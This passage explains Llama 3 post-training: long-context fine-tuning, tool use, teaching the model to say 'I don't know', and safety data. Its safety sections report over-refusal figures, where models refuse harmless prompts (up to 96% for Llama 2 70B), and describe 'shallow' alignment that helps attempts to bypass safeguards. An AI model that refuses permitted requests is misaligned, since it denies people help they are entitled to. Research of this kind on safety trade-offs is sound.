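A few months after Meta's report, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about SFT in *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*. They started from the April version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had an 8,000-token window, and trained it on 40 billion tokens in sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned this model, ProLong, on UltraChat, whose conversations average 1,200 tokens and never exceed 4,100.

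They also tried replacing some of UltraChat with synthetic long examples. Like Meta's, these included questions written from a random chunk and summaries built up in stages. The table shows the average score on six kinds of long-context task:

| Synthetic long data, share of tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55.7 |
| 1% | 54.1 |
| 3% | 53.5 |
| 10% | 53.9 |
| 50% | 43.3 |

The conclusion was the same when a 70B model, rather than an 8B model, wrote the examples. Gao and colleagues measured the share of long data in tokens. Meta's 0.1% is about 5% by that measure, so it belongs between the third and fourth rows of this table, not beside the 1%. The two groups therefore tested similar amounts of long data but disagree about whether it helps.

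Gao and colleagues suggest that the amount of short data explains the difference. Their instruction dataset was much smaller than Meta's, and long examples may be needed only to keep a model from degenerating during extensive training on short ones. This fits Meta's conjecture about DPO. Meta's SFT ran for 8,500 to 9,000 steps. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same ProLong base model on a billion tokens in batches of 4 million, or about 250 steps. If short training gradually reduces long-context ability, the damage could be serious in Meta's case and hard to notice in ProLong's. But nobody in these studies varied only the number of steps.

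In *From 128K to 4M*, Xu, Ping and colleagues (2025) also got good results without long fine-tuning examples. They extended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to windows of 1, 2 and 4 million tokens, then fine-tuned the extended models for about 780 steps on 100,000 examples shorter than 8,000 tokens. The models found a hidden number at every length and position tested. However, Meta's SFT of the starting model had already included long examples, so the experiment can't show that those examples were unnecessary.

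*Cache Me If You Can* (2025) tested this more directly by fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B base model on UltraChat and the Tülu 3 SFT data, which both consist mainly of short examples. The resulting model was almost on par with Meta's Instruct version. The experiment was exploratory, but it is good evidence that an 8B model can manage without Meta's long data. Meta's description of its recipe applies mainly to the 405B model, and Gao and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond models of around 10 billion parameters.

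The content of the short data may matter as well as the amount. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning damaged long-range recall. It attributes this to training signals that favor nearby text and disrupt the parts of attention that locate distant information. A repair that needed no further training raised one model's score on a retrieval test at 256,000 tokens from 65.4% to 76.4%. Hugging Face also blamed reasoning data. Over a third of Meta's SFT examples were code, reasoning or tool use, while UltraChat is general conversation. But the models in Zhou and colleagues' study replace some of the usual attention with a kind that needs less compute, and Llama 3 does not. Xu and colleagues also included mathematics and code in their short data without obvious harm.

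Liu and colleagues used ProLong's approach but disagreed with its conclusion. They extended Instella with ProLong's pre-training data, then took 60% of the SFT tokens from long examples. They report that their synthetic examples notably improved long-context performance, but give no scores for a model trained without them. Their model was smaller and its training sequences reached only 256,000 tokens, so it may have had more left to learn about long documents when fine-tuning began.

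Long examples also affect how a model handles short tasks. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the ProLong base on five datasets separately and tested the results on nine short benchmarks. The three long datasets gave averages of 57.8 to 58.3, compared with 57.5 for Tülu 2 data and 53.4 for UltraChat. Long data did no harm overall, and the choice between the two short datasets mattered more than length. They also found that training on long data made models rely more on the text in the prompt, while short data made them rely more on knowledge from training. A model answering questions about an unusual lease should rely on the lease, but it should not accept every false statement in a prompt. Mixing the two kinds of data reduced the bias, which is a reason to include some long examples even if long-context scores don't require them.

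Long-document data is still improving. In *LongForge* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.4 on nine short benchmarks after training on one new long-document mixture and 64.5 after training on another, compared with 59.9 for the older LongAlign dataset.

### How well Llama 3 used its long window

In Meta's 2024 tests, all three models found a single piece of information hidden in a long document every time, at every document length and position. On multiple-choice questions about novels, the 405B model scored 83.4%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for GPT-4. It also scored 95.2% on QuALITY, another reading test, but the 9.1-point margin of error implies that Meta used only about 21 questions.

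Other researchers found more weaknesses, at least in the 8B model. Xu and colleagues hid a number in up to 128,000 tokens of meaningless text, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes failed to find it. Gao and colleagues reported results on NoCha, a test based on recently published novels. Each item has two contradictory claims about a book, and the model must judge both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. On books under 75,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.3%, ProLong 28.4%, Llama 3.1 70B 42.0% and GPT-4o 55.6%. A model can score below chance if it often gives both claims the same verdict.

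## Tool use, factual knowledge and steerability

People can judge a search query in seconds, unlike an answer about a very long document. Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools with a combination of synthetic data and human annotation. A tool is outside software that the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes three core tools:

- Brave Search, a search engine, for recent events and specific facts.
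- A Python interpreter, for complex calculations and for analyzing uploaded files.
- Wolfram Alpha, a computational engine, for mathematics and science.

Developers can turn each one on or off in the system prompt.

### A request that needs two tools

Suppose the landlord asks how much each of his seven tenants owes for 63 cubic meters of water at this year's local rate. The model plans two steps and writes a search call, such as `brave_search.call(query="Springfield water rate 2024")`. It ends this message with the end-of-message token. Outside software runs the search and adds the result, a rate of $4.20 per cubic meter, to the conversation. The model then writes a second call, `print(round(63 * 4.20 / 7, 2))`, and the Python interpreter returns 37.8. The model replies that each tenant owes $37.80 and ends its turn.

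The model could have made a mistake in any of its three messages, by searching for the wrong town, using last year's rate or forgetting to divide by seven. In an example from Meta's developer documentation, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model calls a weather tool with the right city, but its final answer is about Menlo Park. This may be an editing mistake, but it shows how a wrong answer can follow a correct call.

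### Two changes to the usual loop

Meta collected preferences on single messages for tool use. Annotators compared two candidate messages in the same context, or edited one if both had major problems. The chosen or edited message was added to the conversation, which then continued to the next comparison. Annotators could not rank or edit the tools' outputs, which the model does not write.

If annotators compared only complete answers, a single preference could not show which messages were good. One answer might use the right rate but get the division wrong, while the other did the reverse. Because each step in Meta's method continues from a message a person has approved, the model gets less practice in recovering from its own bad calls. Meta partly made up for this by collecting conversations in which a tool call did not return a satisfactory answer.

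The second change was to leave out rejection sampling, because Meta saw no gains from it on its tool benchmarks. Meta does not explain the lack of gains. One possible reason is that tool calls are short. If the model writes nearly the same search query in most of 30 attempts, there is little to choose from. The reward model also had few tool-use comparisons to learn from.

### From single calls to files

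Meta first fine-tuned the model on synthetic tool-use examples from earlier Llama 3 checkpoints, so that annotators would have less to correct. For examples with a single tool call, a model wrote questions that required a tool, such as ones about events after its training data ended. It then wrote the call, received the real output and wrote an answer. Meta removed about 30% of these examples because the call could not run or the formatting was wrong. This filter would not catch a search that ran but used the wrong query.

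For multi-step use, Llama 3 wrote requests that needed at least two tool calls, then solved them by alternating between reasoning and calls. Meta also collected tasks based on 12 types of uploaded files, including PDFs, spreadsheets and Python code. The tasks included summarizing a document, fixing a bug and plotting data. Human annotation also became progressively harder, moving from single-turn requests to dialogues, and then to data analysis and tasks of more than three steps.

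The model also had to learn when not to use tools. Meta varied the system prompts so that the model would use tools only when they were turned on. But the synthetic questions were designed to need a tool, so a model trained only on them might use one even for an easy question, such as searching the web for the capital of France. Meta therefore added easy math and trivia questions that were answered without tools even though tools were turned on.

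### Functions from public code

Developers also want models to call functions that were not in the training data. The prompt gives a function's name, inputs and description, and the model has to write the correct call. Lambert explains that training data for this looks much like other post-training data, with a system prompt that lists the available tools.

A wide variety of realistic functions is hard to invent, so Meta took functions from the Stack, a collection of public source code. It extracted function calls and their definitions, and filtered out functions that lacked a description or could not run. Llama 3 then wrote a request to match each call. For example, from `split_bill(26460, 7)` it might write, "Split a water bill of $264.60 among seven tenants." If the request left out the number of tenants, the example would teach the model to make up missing inputs.

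The function-calling data included nested calls, where one function's result is the input to another, and parallel calls, which don't depend on one another. For longer conversations, several copies of Llama 3 with different prompts generated the functions, the user's requests, the calls and the responses.

### Tool results in 2024

The table shows accuracy on four tests of calling functions from a description, in percent. BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

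| Model | BFCL | Nexus | API-Bank | API-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1 | 38.5 | 82.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3 405B | 88.5 | 58.7 | 92.3 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4 | 88.3 | 50.3 | 89.0 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 56.1 | 91.3 | 41.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2 | 45.7 | 92.6 | 60.0 |

The 405B model had the highest score on Nexus and was close to the best on BFCL and API-Bank. It was far behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on API-Bench, a result Meta does not mention in its discussion. The 8B model was much weaker on most of the tests. Meta warns in its documentation that the 8B model cannot reliably hold a conversation while tool definitions are in the prompt, and recommends the larger models for that.

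None of these tests covers the core tools. For those, Meta had people compare the 405B model with GPT-4o on 2,000 prompts about running code, making plots and working with uploaded files. Llama 3 clearly won on running code and on plots, but lost on file uploads. GPT-4o ran through OpenAI's Assistants API, so the results may partly reflect the software around each model.

### Finding confident mistakes

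A search engine helps only if the model uses it, and a model that is confidently wrong may not. Meta's principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. To find out what Llama 3 knew, it used a six-step probe:

1. Take a snippet of text from the pre-training data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Sample several answers from Llama 3 to the question.
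4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the snippet as a reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

Suppose a snippet from a local history website says that a town's waterworks opened in 1911. Asked for the year eight times without the snippet, the model gives answers such as 1887, 1902 and 1923, but never 1911. Each answer is informative, because it names a year, but wrong, so Meta trains the model to say that it doesn't know when the waterworks opened. If all eight answers had been 1911, the model should go on answering. If all eight had been "I'm not sure", they would not have been informative, and the model would already be behaving as Meta wanted. Meta does not say how many answers it samples or what happens if half of them are right.

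The model may not be able to recall the fact even though the snippet was in its pre-training data. Meta checks the model's answers against the snippet, much as unit tests check code. The snippet can also be wrong, so Meta collected a small set of labeled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

The results of such a probe apply only to the model tested. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method for the same problem, notes that developers have to probe each model separately. If Meta had trained the 8B model on the 405B model's results, the smaller model would have learned to answer questions that only the larger one could answer correctly. Meta does not say whether it probed each model size.

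### Should fine-tuning avoid new facts?

Meta cites 2024 work by Gekhman and others, which found that models hallucinate more as the share of new knowledge in their fine-tuning data grows. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason, from a study by Kang and others. When a fine-tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it imitates the training answers to other questions it couldn't answer. It makes confident statements if those answers were confident, and should refuse if they were refusals, as in Meta's data.

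A recent experiment supports the principle but shows its cost. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the answers in a fine-tuning dataset into single claims. They asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, five questions about each factual claim and removed claims that it could not consistently recall. They then fine-tuned the base model on the original or the edited answers and asked for biographies of 500 people:

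| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Only claims the model could recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

By these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported ones also fell by half. Almost all the refusals were about people on whom the ordinary model hallucinated. On a second test with a wider range of topics, the edited data also led to some refusals about well-known subjects.

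Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed that new facts do damage, but found a way to avoid most of it. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 questions that the models could already answer and 8,000 that they could not. They then tested them on other questions that they had answered correctly before. These results are for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trends:

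| Training | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, with self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |

Self-distillation penalizes the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that has learned the question format but not the new facts. The penalty resembles the KL term in PPO. With it, the model learned nearly all the new facts and lost few old ones, so post-training can add knowledge without doing much harm.

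When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places with realistic names, it began to make mistakes about real places. When the names were random strings, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones. Meta's refusal data can discourage guessing, but it would not repair old facts that have been overwritten. Leaving new facts out of the data helps with both problems.

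### Does refusal training work?

Meta did not publish a comparison of Llama 3's hallucination rates with and without the probe data. *HALoGEN* (2025) found that Llama 2 and the April 2024 Llama 3 models often refused questions that they should refuse, and suggested that post-training might be the reason. It did not test the July models.

Later work is more skeptical about teaching refusals through fine-tuning. *KARL* argues that models memorize fixed refusal patterns, then refuse harmless questions and do poorly in unfamiliar domains. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also describes poor transfer between domains. Other training can undo learned refusals too. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models optimized for helpfulness tend to answer even unanswerable questions, and *AbstentionBench* (2025) showed that fine-tuning for reasoning makes this worse.

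One alternative is to reward "I don't know" in reinforcement learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Scialom told Latent Space in 2024 that ordinary accuracy scores don't measure this ability. If two models each answer 50% of questions correctly, but one gets the rest wrong while the other gets 10% wrong and says "I don't know" to 40%, he prefers the second. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones gives the first model a score of 0 and the second a score of 40. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores models this way on difficult questions. Only three of the models it tested in November 2025 scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

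Scialom suggested adding "you don't know" as an option to multiple-choice tests. The results may be hard to interpret, because *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models sometimes choose such an option for problems they can solve.

### Following a system prompt throughout a conversation

Steerability is how well developers and users can direct a model's behavior. Meta focused on system prompt instructions about the length, format and tone of answers and the character the model should play. Annotators wrote system prompts, talked with the models, and judged how consistently the models followed the instructions throughout each conversation.

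In Meta's published example, the assistant is a cheerful meal planner for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. It should plan two or three days at a time, and assume three if the user doesn't specify. It should ask whether the user approves of the plan, and provide a grocery list only after they do. Some of these rules can't be tested with a single answer. A model might write an excellent plan but add the grocery list too early, or account for the preschoolers on the first day but leave them out when the user asks for changes.

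Meta used these preferences in reward modeling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. They belong to the general English category, but Meta doesn't say how many there were. It also doesn't report a separate test of how well the finished models follow a system prompt throughout a conversation. Llama 3 did well on IFEval, but that benchmark doesn't test this, because its instructions can be checked from a single answer.

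## Safety data within the same rounds

A model trained to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones unless its training includes examples of refusal. Meta mixed such examples into the ordinary SFT and DPO data instead of adding a separate safety stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* breaks down the helpfulness data by category but doesn't give the amount of safety data.

### Violation rate and false refusal rate

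Meta optimized for two measures. The violation rate is how often the model's answers break a safety policy when prompts try to elicit something harmful. The false refusal rate is how often the model refuses harmless prompts on safety grounds. This excludes the "I don't know" answers that Meta trained the model to give when it can't recall a fact.

Suppose a developer tests four models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

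| Model | Violation rate | False refusal rate | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Cautious | 2% | 30% | 168 |
| Balanced | 6% | 5% | 189 |

Violation rate alone would favor a model that refuses every request. Of the last two models, the cautious one gives four fewer harmful answers but refuses 25 more harmless requests, so it is preferable only if a harmful answer is more than about six times as bad as a needless refusal. That may be true of answers about weapons but not of rude jokes.

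For *Llama 2*, human raters used a scale of 1 to 5 to score answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Safe but unhelpful answers got a 3, which did not count as a violation.

The same trade-off appears when a developer adds Llama Guard 3, a separate 8B safety classifier from Meta. In English, screening both prompts and answers cut the 405B model's violation rate by 86% but roughly doubled its false refusals. Screening only the answers cut violations by 75% and raised false refusals by 25%. For the balanced model in the table, changes of that size would give a violation rate of about 0.8% and a false refusal rate of about 10% with full screening, or about 1.5% and 6% with answers only.

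### Harmful and borderline prompts

Meta collected harmful prompts and, for contrast, borderline prompts that resemble them but deserve a helpful answer. One of Meta's examples asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Similarly, a landlord might ask how to shut off the water to one apartment before the plumber arrives. The model should answer this request but refuse a similar one for ways to make the apartment unlivable so that the tenant leaves.

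Llama 3's safety data came mainly from people working for outside vendors, while models wrote most of the answers in its other fine-tuning data. Meta found errors and inconsistencies in the safety data, particularly where its policies were subtle, and built AI-assisted tools to help check it. In its experiments, the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. To cover cases the human writers had missed, Meta also generated synthetic harmful prompts, some by altering existing ones and others with a method that deliberately varies prompts along several dimensions.

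A correct refusal can still be unpleasant to read, so Meta wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals. It had a model rewrite older examples to match the guideline, had people edit some of them, and trained a classifier to check the tone. Meta reports that the wording improved significantly, but it has not published the guideline. In the landlord's case, a good refusal might briefly decline to help drive the tenant out and mention the legal procedure for ending a lease, without lecturing.

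### Safety in supervised fine-tuning

For SFT, Meta combined all the safety and helpfulness data, as it had for Llama 2, and added the borderline examples, using a higher proportion of them in the more difficult risk areas. If every training prompt about getting a tenant out ended in a refusal, the model could learn to refuse whenever the subject came up. Examples with the same vocabulary and a helpful answer train it not to refuse based on the subject alone.

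Meta published no comparison of training with and without borderline data, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran one in *FalseReject*, using the base version of the April Llama 3 8B. They fine-tuned it on 12,000 general examples from Tülu 3's data, with or without 1,300 borderline prompts whose answers distinguish safe readings from unsafe ones. With the borderline data, outright refusals fell from 43% to 1% on new borderline prompts from the same source, and from 55% to 35% on an independent set. The independent set is a more realistic guide to how well the training generalizes. The model handled harmful requests slightly better, if anything, on four tests.

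### Safety in DPO, and what "orthogonal" pairs are

Meta also put harmful and borderline prompts into the preference data for DPO, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A refusal should be the chosen answer for a harmful prompt and the rejected answer for a borderline one. Meta found pairs "particularly effective" when the two answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space.

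An embedding space represents texts as vectors, as in Meta's removal of near-duplicates. Orthogonal vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. A refusal and instructions for driving out a tenant would have much less in common than two refusals that differ only in politeness. Meta does not name the embedding space, explain how it built the pairs or report how large the benefit was.

The explanation that Razin and colleagues gave for falling probabilities suggests why this might help. In the simplest case, the training step follows the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $s$, the cosine of the angle between that difference and the chosen vector is

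$$\frac{1-s}{\sqrt{2(1-s)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-s}{2}}.$$

For two very similar answers, with $s = 0.9$, this is 0.22, so the step points almost sideways. For orthogonal answers it is 0.71. The experimental results fit this idea. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labeled answers from a varied set of models, the chosen answers became more probable and the refusal rate did not collapse. But the inner product of the answers' final internal vectors did not predict which pairs would cause problems, so the choice of space matters.

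Preference pairs can also be too easy to tell apart. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on safety pairs from different sources and counted how many of 100 harmful requests led to answers that GPT-4o gave the worst possible harmfulness score. For Llama 2 7B, 10% of requests did so when a reward model had picked the best and worst of the model's own answers, compared with 53% when GPT-4o had written the chosen answers and the model had written the rejected ones. The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general benchmarks.

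A linear classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model had probably learned GPT-4o's style rather than anything about safety. Equalizing the answers' length, formatting or relevance did not solve the problem. Across all the datasets, safety was best when the chosen and rejected answers were moderately easy to separate.

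This doesn't necessarily contradict Meta. Orthogonality describes how two answers to one prompt differ, while the classifier depends on a single rule that works across the whole dataset. The answers in each pair can differ greatly in content even if the chosen answers don't all share a recognizable style. Borderline prompts also help, because a model that picks whatever resembles a refusal will get them wrong.

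### Model size, language and length

Meta found that an 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than a 70B model to reach comparable safety, so it used different safety mixes for different model sizes. It attributes the difference to larger models being better at distinguishing harmful prompts from borderline ones, which gives them a better balance between the rates of unsafe responses and false refusals.

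Safety training in English did not transfer readily to other languages, where policies can depend on local context. Some languages benefited from data in other languages, while others needed more of their own. Meta gradually added harmful and borderline examples for each language while monitoring the rates of violations and false refusals. Llama Guard was also less effective outside English. Using it to screen both prompts and responses reduced violations by 48% in Italian and 51% in Thai.

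Long contexts can contain unsafe behavior that the model then imitates. Meta therefore added SFT examples in which the assistant responds safely even when the context contains such behavior. This greatly reduced violations, with little or no effect on false refusals.

### Meta's results and outside measurements

Meta's safety benchmarks have more than 4,000 prompts for each capability or language. The 405B model violated policy much less often than a competing open model but refused more harmless prompts. With Llama Guard, it was at least as safe as two commercial systems in every supported language. Meta has not released the benchmarks or named the competitors, and acknowledges that nobody outside the company can reproduce the figures. The comparison may also favor Llama 3, since Meta trained it to follow its own policies.

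Outsiders have measured both kinds of error. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, used about 1,000 safe prompts that several leading models had refused, and about 600 harmful ones:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (April) | 69.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 70B (April) | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 9.0% |
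| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |

Across the 32 models tested, those that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more safe ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Compared with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 mostly answered more prompts of both kinds. But Llama 3.1 8B, released in July, refused more harmful prompts and fewer safe ones than Llama 3 70B, released in April, which suggests that Meta's recipe had also improved. Part of that advantage may come from how the safe prompts were selected, because they were ones that earlier models, probably including Llama 3 70B, had refused.

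The table gives only limited support to Meta's finding about size. The 70B and 405B models refused far fewer safe prompts than the 8B model but also accepted far more harmful ones, so neither clearly has a better balance than the 8B model. The results also differ widely by subject, which the totals don't show. The 405B model accepted none of the harmful prompts about self-harm but 61.6% of those about sexual content, a subject on which developers' policies vary.

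False refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had refused. Llama 3.1 405B complied fully with 56% of them, gave a safe partial answer to 18%, and refused about 25% outright. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied fully with less than half.

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models to adopt a persona, such as a woman or a Muslim, and rate how offensive a text was. Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of these harmless requests, compared with 23.5% for the April Llama 3 8B and 6.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama models and Llama 3.1 refused especially often when the persona was a Black or white person.

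Llama 3.1's violation rates look poor by 2026 standards. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), the 8B model gave unsafe answers to 24.1% of plain prompts about hate and bias, compared with 1.4% to 15.9% for newer open models from other developers, most of them much larger. In French, MLCommons' *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* rates the largest model "Good", the middle of five grades. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes the benchmark, warns that the margin of error can span several grades.

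Llama 4, Meta's next generation of models, still had a similar weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists Llama 4 Maverick at 0.66 out of 1 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, compared with 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe lookalikes, Maverick scored 0.97 and Sonnet 0.96. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists that test as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes well between good models.

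### How deep does the training go?

These rates count whole answers. Researchers have also asked which parts of an answer safety training changes. They take a refusal and compare the next-token probabilities of the trained model and its base model at every position $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

In many models the difference is large for the first few tokens and small after that. Both *ShallowDefend* (2026) and *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) treat this "shallow" alignment as an established weakness. A model that has mainly learned to begin a refusal has learned little about stopping once an answer has gone wrong. Meta's testers noticed that a model could have difficulty recovering once it had started producing harmful content.

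One likely cause is that the rest of a refusal is easy to predict from its beginning. Suppose a model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later token 98%, because the preceding words already make the refusal clear. SFT pushes up each token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so it pushes almost 50 times as hard on the first token. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that the signal from later tokens can stay weak throughout training in both SFT and DPO. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the problem to gradients concentrated on early tokens.

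Different data or a different training schedule can extend the change further into the response. Zhang and colleagues compared Meta's official Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller successor to Llama 3.1, with a version they had fine-tuned from the same base using their borderline examples. Beyond the fifth token, their version differed from the base much more than Meta's did. A larger difference doesn't necessarily make a model safer, but their training also maintained or improved resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The answers in their data explain which readings of a request are safe, so a model can learn more from the later tokens than it would from those of a stock refusal.

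*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Training in stages roughly tripled the total suppression compared with standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. DPO therefore doesn't have to produce shallow safety, which affects only the first few tokens of an answer, though Meta has published nothing that shows how far into an answer the effect of its own safety DPO extends.

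A model's internal vectors can also indicate that an answer is harmful even where the model doesn't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the header that marks the assistant's turn into partly written answers and examined the vectors at that point. The further a harmful answer had gone, the more clearly those vectors distinguished it from a harmless one. A system can insert the header during generation and use these vectors to stop a harmful answer partway through.
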